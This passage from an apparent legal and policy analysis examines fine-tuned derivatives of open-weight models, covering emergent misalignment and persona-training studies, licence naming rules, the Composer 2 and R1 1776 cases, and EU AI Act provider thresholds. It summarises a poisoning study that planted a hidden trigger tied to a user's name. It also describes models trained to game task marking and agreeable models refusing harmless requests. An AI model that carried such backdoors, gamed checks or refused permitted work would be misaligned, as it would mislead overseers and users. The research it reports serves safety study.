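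These findings weaken a developer's claim that a modifier created the vicious character from nothing, because the developer's training supplied the material and a small data set brought it out. But the training data of any model trained on a large part of the internet will include many villains, and the developer had trained the finished assistant to behave differently. If a hostile editor cut a cruel film from someone else's footage, few people would call it the original director's film. Whether the developer should have restricted access to the model is a separate question that may matter more for liability.

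### Deliberate character training

Developers also use fine-tuning to give a model its initial character. Lambert describes character training as further training to shape a model's traits, values and manner rather than its skills. Anthropic, for example, used it on its Claude 3 models to encourage curiosity and open-mindedness.

Modifiers can also give a model a new persona. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a method for doing this and used it to give three open-weight models 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They trained the models on written descriptions of a persona and on texts in which a model reflects on its own character.

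To measure the effect of character training, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which it had picked. Another AI model judged which trait each of 25,000 answers showed. They then used the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their wins and losses, to rank about 150 traits. The training strengthened the models' preferences among the traits, and different original models ended up with similar personas.

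Changing a model's persona does not necessarily remove its refusals. Lambert shows several versions of Llama 3.1 8B declining to answer a question about where to buy steroids, though the sarcastic version mocks the user's ambitions and the caring one gently suggests healthier approaches. A test that counted only refusals would miss this change in personality, which users would notice at once.

*Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* applied a similar method to the five personality traits that psychologists use most, including agreeableness and neuroticism. On Llama 3.1 8B, small LoRA adapters raised or lowered all five traits with little loss of capability, but the traits were not fully independent. Greater agreeableness made the model less willing to help with harmful requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones.

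The same experiments compared an adapter with a system prompt over 15-turn conversations. Both made the model less open, but the prompt's effect wore off while the adapter's lasted. A developer therefore has more reason to say that its model's character was replaced by fine-tuning than by a system prompt.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In the table above, six of the eight models kept their capability scores within 1.7 percentage points, while seven of the eight behaved worse. But Ministral-3-14B had both the largest shift in behaviour and the largest loss of capability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes rather than malicious answers. All eight models gave somewhat fewer coherent answers after fine-tuning, though the drop was very small for the two newest.

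*Personality Vector* (2025) compared the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of versions fine-tuned for particular personalities. The activations diverged when the models answered a personality questionnaire but showed no significant difference when they solved school maths problems.

This is unsurprising given how little data fine-tuning uses. A set of 6,000 examples of 300 tokens each would contain 1.8 million tokens. OLMo-3-7B was originally trained on more than five trillion, over two million times as many. Fine-tuning on so little text can change which of its existing behaviours a model shows, but it cannot supply most of the model's knowledge of medicine, law or Python. If a fine-tuned model gives competent instructions for fraud, the competence probably comes from the original developer's training and the willingness from the modifier's fine-tuning.

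Further fine-tuning can also quickly restore a model's original behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on 120 examples of secure code. The rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero, although some bad behaviour remained on a broader set of tests. A developer could cite this as a sign that its work survived the modification, but it could then hardly argue that the modifier had destroyed the model's identity.

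Training a model on a useful skill can also change its character, depending on the method. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and tested it for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Two training methods caused almost no change in these traits, and at larger amounts of training they consistently caused less change than the others. A company that fine-tunes a model on its repair records can therefore reduce the risk of such changes by choosing its method carefully.

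Most of these experiments used small adapters trained on a few thousand examples, and none covered the heavy further training used to make some renamed models. After such training, it may no longer be true that the model's capabilities come from the original developer and its character from the modifier.

### Poisoned data that needs clean data to work

A modifier might test a data set by training a model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss poisoned data. Some poisoned data had little or no effect on its own but gave the model a hidden behaviour when mixed with clean data.

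In the main experiment, researchers told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers. All the requests came from a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

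More training does not explain this, because the poisoned lists still had no effect when the researchers trained on them alone for as many steps. When they removed the name from the data, the effect vanished in all nine versions of the experiment.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean data helps the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model has no reason to link German to the name in particular. The clean lists show the same task without the name and without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. They express the idea in a simple formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

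L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

The number of poisoned examples is p, the number of clean ones is n, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76 per cent. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the good match with the experiment does not prove the theory.

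The effect also appeared, more weakly, with harmful behaviour. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the marking of simple tasks under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate was 4.5 per cent, so a test using such a prompt would have found almost nothing wrong.

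This makes fault harder to trace. A company could buy two data sets, test each separately, find no problem and still produce a harmful derivative model by combining them. Testers using the side-by-side test that Hacker and Holweg propose could also wrongly clear that model if they did not know the trigger. But Clarke and colleagues built their poisoned data on purpose and tested only two small language models and a simple image classifier, so their results show that the problem is possible but not that it is common.

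### Whether a usable measure of changed character exists

A fair test compares the fine-tuned model with the original exactly as its developer released it, using the same system prompt, questions and settings for both. Conversation length also matters, because a model's character can drift without any change to its weights. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds that the default assistant persona corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and calls the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Some kinds of natural conversation can shift that position.

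The original model is the right baseline for deciding whether character has changed. To find out why it changed, a tester also needs a control, another copy fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses data sets that contain the same questions and differ only in whether the answers are good or bad. In a lawsuit, an expert could build such a control if the modifier had kept its training data and settings. Even the control may not be neutral. In the *Persona Cartography* experiments, training a model to have no unusual personality made it apologise for mistakes it had not made, almost as often as training it to be agreeable did.

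Whether fine-tuning appears to have changed a model's behaviour can depend on the test. Domingues and colleagues gave Betley's eight questions to all their fine-tuned models. The models trained on insecure code scored zero on average, even though they had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. A developer and a claimant could each find a respectable test that supported their side, so someone without a stake in the outcome should choose the questions before anyone sees the results.

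Most of these studies use an AI model as the judge and count an answer as misaligned if its score passes a cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) varied the cut-off and found that the misalignment rates changed but the pattern before and after fine-tuning did not. Comparisons using the same judge and cut-off are therefore more reliable than any single percentage. If a law treated a model as a different one once its misalignment rate reached 10 per cent, the outcome would depend on scoring details that few legislators would want to write into a statute.

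Small samples add noise to the measured rate of misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in 6 per cent of its answers, a tester who collects 50 independent answers has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. With 100 answers, the measured rate will usually fall between 1 and 11 per cent. Repeating one question many times reduces the noise less than the number of answers suggests, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

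Differences between random seeds are another source of noise, and their importance depends on the legal question. A tester can decide whether a particular derivative model has changed by examining only that model, but needs to know how often the same training produces the change to decide whether the model's developer or modifier could have foreseen it. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each data set, so their results are better evidence of whether a model changed than of whether the change was foreseeable.

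There is therefore a usable measure for comparing a derivative model with its original. It should report several kinds of behaviour separately from one another and from capability. It can show that a small data set has changed a model's character, which a test based on computing power would miss. Deciding how much change is too much still takes the kind of judgment O'Brien made about the ribbons.

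### From the laboratory to harm in use

Researchers choose data and questions that are likely to reveal an effect. Domingues and colleagues used data sets that had already caused misalignment, and Wang and colleagues asked questions that might bring it out, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An AI repair assistant in a factory may never get such a question. It might do serious damage by giving one wrong instruction about a pressure valve, and these tests would not detect that kind of error.

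Wang and colleagues call training on made-up wrong answers an artificial setting. When they fine-tuned models on text people had written naturally, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. This suggests accidental misalignment may be less common than the headline experiments imply, but one company's tests cannot establish how common it is.

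No one can convert a laboratory rate into a number of injuries without knowing how many derivative models people use, what they ask them and how often they act on a bad answer. An insurer could not set a premium from the 20 per cent rate in Betley's experiment, and a court should not treat it as the chance that a particular modified model caused a particular loss.

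## How modified open-weight models are named, licensed and traced

A company can sell a modified model without naming the original, and its customers may have no easy way to find out which model it is based on. What they learn about its origin depends mostly on the original model's licence terms and on whether the company follows them.

### Names in open-source software

Open-source programmers could be blamed for other people's bugs long before anyone fine-tuned a language model, because their licences let people change a program and pass it on. The preamble of the GNU General Public License, version 2 (1991), says that people who receive a modified program should know it is not the original, so that problems introduced by others do not harm the original authors' reputations. The licence therefore requires modifiers to put a prominent, dated notice on the files they change.

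Clause 4 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), headed "Integrity of The Author's Source Code", requires open-source licences to let people distribute software built from modified code, but allows the licences to require a different name or version number. The accompanying explanation is that users have a right to know who is responsible for their software, and authors have a right to protect their reputations. The clause lets an author insist that a distorted version be distributed under another name but, unlike the integrity right in copyright law, does not help the author stop the distortion.

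The clause also lets a licence require modifiers to publish their changes as patches, which users apply to an untouched copy of the original. A LoRA adapter works in much the same way. If a modifier publishes only the adapter, users get the base model from its developer and can see who supplied which part. They can't see this if the modifier publishes weights with the adapter already merged in.

In 2006 Debian, a version of the Linux operating system maintained by volunteers, renamed its version of the Firefox browser Iceweasel. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, let anyone change the code but controlled the name as a trademark. Mozilla wanted to approve Debian's patches and have the official logo appear with the name. Debian had left the logo out because the logo's licence did not meet its rules on free software. Debian went back to "Firefox" in 2016, after Mozilla accepted that the patches did not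 harm the browser's quality.

Iceweasel, Debian's renamed version of Firefox, was still almost entirely Mozilla's work. Mozilla required a new name for versions with changes it hadn't approved. This rule was easy to apply because nobody had to measure how much Debian had changed, but it also means that a new name is poor evidence that the software is very different.

### What model licences require

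Model developers have not settled on a common rule about names, and Meta and Google give opposite instructions.

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who makes available a model created or fine-tuned using Llama must begin the model's name with "Llama". They must also include a copyright notice in a text file and display "Built with Llama" somewhere such as a website or the product's documentation. Meta set similar terms for Llama 3.2.

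The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's answers. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not allow this, but Meta has permitted it since Llama 3.1 as long as the modifier credits Llama. Such a model may therefore have to carry the Llama name even though it contains none of Llama's weights.

Under Google's *External Gemma Model Variant Guidelines*, modifiers must not use "gemma" in a model's name, but they can mention it in the description or add it after their own model's name in the repository's address. They also must not suggest that Google endorses the model. The older *Gemma Terms of Use* also required prominent notices on modified files. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a move to the Apache 2.0 licence. This standard open-source licence has a similar rule about modified files and gives no general permission to use the developer's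 trademarks.

Google's approach is better suited to harmful derivative models. If someone fine-tuned Llama until it threatened its users, Meta's licence would require them to start the new model's name with "Llama". This requirement gives Meta publicity from good derivative models, but it would also weaken Meta's complaint if it were blamed for harmful ones.

Moonshot AI requires a credit only from large businesses. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT licence with one extra condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The licence for Kimi K2.5, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, has the same condition but requires the name "Kimi K2.5".

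In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) asked members of an open-source mailing list what they thought of this condition. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display its maker's name or logo. Maffulli noted that some people thought the condition conflicted with the Open Source Definition. The condition does differ from clause 4 of the definition, which lets the original author keep the program's name off modified versions.

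The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps the display thresholds but exempts internal use and use through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners", which are companies that run the model for others. It also requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison points out that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

| Original model | Name of a derivative model | Credit or notice |
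|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Must begin with "Llama" | "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation |
| Gemma 4 | Should not contain "gemma" | Notices in modified files |
| Kimi K2.5 | No special rule | "Kimi K2.5" in the interface of large commercial products |
| Kimi K3 | No special rule | "Kimi K3" in the interface of large commercial products, with exemptions for internal use and certified partners |

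None of these terms requires people who modify a model to explain how its behaviour has changed. A notice that someone changed a file is useful for ordinary software, because a programmer can compare the two versions line by line. Nobody can identify a change in behaviour by reading two sets of weights, so the same notice is much less useful to the user of a model.

### Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its AI code editor, on 19 March 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), the company promised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and compared the model with two earlier Composers. It attributed the improvement to its first "continued pretraining run", a form of heavy further training, but did not mention that this training had started from Kimi K2.5.

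VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn found the connection within hours. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a proxy server and read the requests, in which the model's identifier included "kimi-k2p5-rl". "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote, in a post that received 2.6 million views. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did the same for Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery.

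Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the link the same day. Aman Sanger, one of the company's founders, said it "was a miss" not to name Kimi in the launch post and promised to do so for the next model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership".

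It is unclear whether Cursor broke Moonshot's licence. *Cursor Ships Composer 2* reports that Cursor's revenue had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in February 2026. That is about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, so the public licence would apparently have required Cursor to display "Kimi K2.5" in its editor. Moonshot's statement did not give the terms of the partnership, which may have differed from the public licence. Under the later K3 licence, a company as large as Cursor could keep the Kimi name off its product by renting the model from a certified host.

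### How much of Composer 2 came from Kimi

According to VentureBeat, Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power used to build Composer 2. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining. The two claims differ because Composer 2 also underwent extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining.

Cursor built its next model, Composer 2.5, from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training took 85 per cent of the computing budget. If Cursor calculated both figures in the same way, Kimi's share fell from 25 to 15 per cent even though the starting point was identical, because total computing rose from 4 to about 6.7 times the amount used for Kimi K2.5. The percentage reflects how much computing Cursor used, and is little guide to how much of Kimi remains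 in the model. In *King v. Innovation Books*, the court similarly declined to judge a credit mainly by how little of the film came from the story.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives better evidence of what changed. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that closely imitated real sessions in its editor. The second phase updated all the weights, whereas most of the experiments on emergent misalignment trained only a small adapter.

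Cursor also shaped how the model worked with people by rewarding good communication and coding style and penalising habits such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. It watched for new habits, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and occasionally added rewards to correct them. Cursor made these choices deliberately, so it has a fair claim to be the author of at least this part of the model's character.

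The report also compares the two models' scores on two public tests and on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' coding sessions.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, as run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, as reported by its developer | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | No figure | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 gained 25.3 points on Cursor's own test, but on SWE-bench Multilingual it scored only 0.7 points above the result Moonshot had reported for Kimi. A modifier could cite the first result to claim it had made a new model, or the second to blame the original developer. Both tests measure coding ability, so they don't show whether Composer 2 kept Kimi's character.

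Sanger had told Bloomberg that Composer 2 was trained only on code and could not write poems. That could be true only of Cursor's share of the training, because Cursor says it started from a general-purpose model. A customer who believed Sanger would have had little reason to check Composer 2 for attitudes inherited from a general chatbot.

Cursor did improve its disclosure. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked the team behind it. Cursor also told users in the launch announcement for Composer 2.5 that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. That is close to the label a disclosed derivative needs, but a description of how the model's behaviour differs from Kimi's would make it more useful.

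### R1 1776

The AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a fine-tuned version of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, in February 2025. R1 often refused questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, or repeated the government's position. Perplexity collected about 40,000 prompts on roughly 300 such subjects, trained the model to answer them and published the new weights. It said the model now gave factual answers and reasoned as well as before.

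Perplexity named its modified model R1 1776, keeping DeepSeek's "R1" and adding the year of the American Declaration of Independence. In its announcement, Perplexity stated which model it had started from and what it had set out to change. Perplexity was describing its own product, so a careful buyer would still want an independent test.

From DeepSeek's point of view, Perplexity had removed intentional behaviour. But DeepSeek would struggle to show that a frank answer about Taiwan harmed its reputation, just as Konami might have struggled to show that the improved schoolboy character in *Tokimeki Memorial* harmed its own.

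The announcement would also help to settle responsibility. If R1 1776 defamed someone in an answer about Chinese politics, Perplexity could hardly deny that it had trained the model to answer questions on that subject. The announcement would help little if the model wrote insecure code, and a tester would need to compare R1 1776 with the original R1.

### Licences on Hugging Face

People noticed what Cursor and Perplexity did because both companies are prominent, but most modifiers attract far less attention. Many publish their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, where researchers have audited the licence records.

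*Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) summarises an audit by Jewitt and colleagues that followed 124,278 supply chains through Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, from 3,338 datasets through 6,664 models to 28,516 applications. Of the models labelled as having a permissive licence, 95.8 per cent lacked the required licence text, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Where a model had both, only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved its notice. That last figure rests on few models, about 213 (3.2 per cent of 6,664).

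Licence terms also tend to become looser along the chain. Another study by Jewitt and colleagues found that restrictive clauses disappeared in 35.5 per cent of steps from a model to an application. Yuskeselieva suggests that some developers may be unsure what counts as redistribution after they fine-tune and rename a model.

Yuskeselieva reports that 74.2 per cent of applications on GitHub complied with licence requirements, against under 10 per cent on Hugging Face. The design of the sites probably contributes to this gap. Hugging Face encourages people to add a licence tag to a model's page, while programmers on GitHub customarily put the licence itself in a file beside the code. If design is part of the cause, a required field or an automatic copy of the licence might do more than another warning to developers.

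These audits measure paperwork, and a page can clearly name the base model but lack the licence text. The 95.8 per cent figure is therefore not the share of models whose origin is unknown. But licences often fail to keep the original developer's name attached to modified versions.

Cloud services make this worse because customers who use a model through a hosting company never receive the files that contain the notices. Yuskeselieva argues that the duty to give credit still applies legally, but the people it was meant to inform never see the credit. Some of them could see it under Kimi K3's display rule, which covers what appears on users' screens, but the rule's exemption for certified hosts leaves a large gap for cloud customers.

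Modifiers also have their own reasons for what they disclose. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make derivative image models. The interviewees used tools for recording a model's sources partly to build their reputations, and wanted recognition for what their fine-tuning had added. They were also unsure how to divide responsibility with the developers of the base models. A modifier who has publicly claimed a model's style as original work would find it awkward to blame the base developer for that style later.

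### Tests that infer a model's origin

When a modifier does not name the base model, a tester may still be able to identify it, most easily by comparing the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so related models will have similar values in the same positions. Models trained separately from random starting points will lack this similarity, even if they give similar answers.

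Each step of training can change a model's weights only slightly. Cursor reports that the changes it uploaded after each step of Composer 2's reinforcement learning could be compressed to a handful of gigabytes, while Willison gives the size of the Kimi K2.5 files as 595 gigabytes. These figures do not show how far Composer 2 ended up from Kimi, because many small steps can add up to a large change. A tester cannot compare weights at all if the modifier keeps the modified weights on its own servers.

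In that case, the tester has to rely on the model's answers. The tester gives the same prompts to the suspected derivative, the suspected original and several unrelated models, and checks whether the first two agree unusually often. Yuskeselieva reports that a test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, which needs only the access a cloud service provides, achieved a precision of 90 to 95 per cent on benchmarks covering more than 600 models.

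A test's precision is the share of the models it flags that are derivatives. At 90 per cent precision, one flagged model in ten is not a derivative. Precision depends partly on what share of the tested models are derivatives. Suppose a test catches 85 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flags 6 per cent of other models. If 500 of 1,000 tested models are derivatives, it correctly flags 425 and wrongly flags 30, so precision is 93 per cent. If only 100 of the 1,000 are derivatives, it correctly flags 85 and wrongly flags 54, and precision falls to 61 per cent.

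A positive result would therefore be a good reason for a court to order a modifier to hand over its training records, but weak proof by itself. Distillation is another difficulty, because a distilled model may also agree closely with the original. Meta's naming rule requires the Llama name for both fine-tuned and distilled models, but whether a model was fine-tuned or distilled could decide a claim about a defect in the original weights.

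### Derivative models and harms that go unrecorded

Studies of public models don't count derivatives that are kept private. Six of the 19 people whom Kang and colleagues interviewed shared their models only on private servers on the chat platform Discord. The researchers recruited partly through Discord and did not take a random sample, so these interviews can't show what share of all derivative models is private. But a factory that fine-tunes a model on its repair records has no reason to publish it, and if that model were Kimi K3, the licence would not require the factory to display the model's name for internal use.

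Known cases of hidden base models are not a fair sample either, because other companies may have hidden their models' origins more carefully. Fynn identified Composer 2 because Cursor had left "kimi" in the identifier and had not blocked the interception. If Cursor had changed the identifier to a random number, finding the connection might have taken much longer.

Harm is even harder to trace. Kang and colleagues mention GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber fine-tuned on posts from an online forum and uploaded to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. Someone who received abuse written by such a model would see only the messages and might reasonably assume that a person had written them. A complaint to the police or a website would then contain nothing to connect the abuse with an AI model, let alone with the developer of the base model.

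People injured by a commercial product usually know its name, but they may not know which AI model it was built on, and the company may have replaced that model by the time anyone investigates. To find the original developer, an injured person may need the hosting company's logs, which help only if the host recorded which version of the model produced the response and kept the record long enough. The lack of recorded injuries from derivative models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

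## Regulation: when the modifier becomes the provider

A regulator can require someone to test and document a model in advance, without waiting for an injury and tracing its cause. The EU AI Act assigns most of that work to the model's provider, so a modifier's duties depend largely on whether fine-tuning makes them a provider too.

According to the European Commission, a provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission counts as general-purpose any language model trained with more than 10^23 operations (single steps of arithmetic).

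Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from the first two duties. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

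These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### From two recitals to a one-third rule

The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act itself does not settle who must comply after someone fine-tunes a model. The best clues are in two recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties. Recital 97 mentions that people can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". According to Recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification should cover only that modification. The provider could, for example, add details of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

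Recital 109 does not make clear whether it covers only developers that modify their own models or anyone who modifies a model. Hacker and Holweg prefer the second reading because an original developer often won't know about other people's fine-tuning. In their example, an organisation uses hate speech from the forum 4chan to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If only original developers could be providers, nobody would have to assess the resulting "hate bot".

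In its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission also accepted that modifiers can become providers, but only rarely. Under the main test, quoted by the news site PYMNTS, a modifier becomes a provider only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

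Modifiers often can't find out how much computing power was used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that substitute thresholds apply if a modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these thresholds are a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

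The original developer can train its own model as much as it likes without legally creating a new one. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), all such training belongs to the same model's lifecycle, and the threshold applies only to other companies. Cursor could therefore become a new provider through the same training that Moonshot AI could do without creating a new model.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and new training data. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, so its duties don't end. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

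### A worked example

A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. For each one, processing a token takes about two operations, and working out how to correct the weight takes about four more. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens therefore took:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations

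The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Suppose a modifier fine-tunes the model on 3 million tokens, enough for 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^6) ≈ 5.8 × 10^17 operations

This is about 1/2,000,000 of the threshold. Ten passes through the data would still reach only about 1/200,000 of it. The modifier would have to train the model on more than 6 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

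The substitute threshold would be much lower. This model took less than 10^25 operations to train, so the substitute would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or about 174 billion tokens, unless the Commission had designated the model as a systemic risk. A company that trained the model on a trillion tokens would exceed the substitute threshold but not the ordinary one. The company could therefore count as a provider only because the original developer had not published its training figures.

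Heavy further training can far exceed the threshold. Cursor said that Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as Kimi K2.5's, or about nine times the threshold.

Cursor might still argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. In preliminary guidelines from April 2025, the Commission cited models that can only write code as an example of narrow models. Hacker and Holweg disagree, because the same coding model might write software for medical devices, trading systems and cars. If the Commission's view prevailed, a company could train a general-purpose model so heavily on code that the rules for general-purpose models no longer applied to the result.

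### What computing power does not measure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains why regulators count the operations used in training. Models trained with more computing power tend to make better predictions and be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them. Counting operations is a reasonable way to decide which newly built models deserve attention.

Training compute works less well for modifications, even as a guide to capability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Davidson and colleagues on cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where they involved fine-tuning, it typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

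The computing power used to fine-tune a model is almost no guide to how much the model's character changes. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can cause emergent misalignment, so a modifier could make the 32-billion-parameter model hostile with one two-millionth of the computing power set as the threshold.

The Commission could try to rely on the broader "significant change" test, since Orrick notes that computing power is not the only criterion. But a model that becomes cruel without learning anything new has not gained in generality or capability. The test also covers systemic risk, but the Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a hostile model of modest ability may fall outside the test altogether. The Commission would have a stronger case if someone removed the refusals from one of the most advanced models.

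The modifier could also cite the European Commission's summary of the rule, in which the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third figure as if it were the whole test. But the Commission also calls for a case-by-case assessment in the same summary, so neither side could be sure of winning.

Lowering the threshold alone would not fix this. If the hostile model did not pose systemic risk, its new provider would have to describe the training data and the changes, but would not have to test the model's behavior. A rule meant to catch changes in character would need both a lower threshold and a required comparison with the original model.

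Below the threshold, nobody has a clear duty under the Act to check how fine-tuning affected the model's behaviour, unless the use is high-risk. The original developer is responsible under the Act for the model it released, but it is not the provider of a derivative it may not know about. The modifier is not a model provider either. If it builds the model into a chatbot, it may have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and it can still be liable for harm under general liability law or the EU's Product Liability Directive.

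### High-risk systems and Article 25

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which consist of a model and whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. A system is high-risk if it is intended for certain sensitive purposes, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, arrange human oversight and put the system through a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements.

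Under Article 25(1), another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 25 then ends the original provider's role for that system, though the original provider generally has to cooperate with the new one. By contrast, when a company becomes the provider of a modified model, the original provider remains a provider too.

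The naming rule requires no measurement of how much the system has changed. Hacker and Holweg justify it by arguing that a company that brands a system presents itself as responsible and leads its customers to trust the system. The court in *King v. Innovation Books* had a similar concern about the "Stephen King's" credit.

Hacker and Holweg would extend this rule to general-purpose models. If a business called Prompt Company offered its staff a lightly customised model as "PromptCompany-GPT", it would become the model's provider. It could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". The rule is therefore easy to follow, but it also gives companies a reason to choose names that don't tell users who is responsible. The Commission defines a model provider more narrowly, as a company that has both put its name on the model and developed it or had it developed.

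The rule on substantial modification has no compute threshold. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the initial conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. In the paper's main example, a retailer buys a system for ranking job applicants, then later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably substantial.

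Schnurr is less sure about smaller changes, such as retraining the same system every year on recent applications, which might slightly shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. He suggests that official guidance should focus on whether a change significantly affects bias or robustness, and lists fine-tuning, new system prompts and weaker safeguards among the changes that might matter. Under this approach, a modifier could become a provider by training a recruitment system on a small data set that made it discriminate, even though that training would barely count towards the threshold in the one-third rule.

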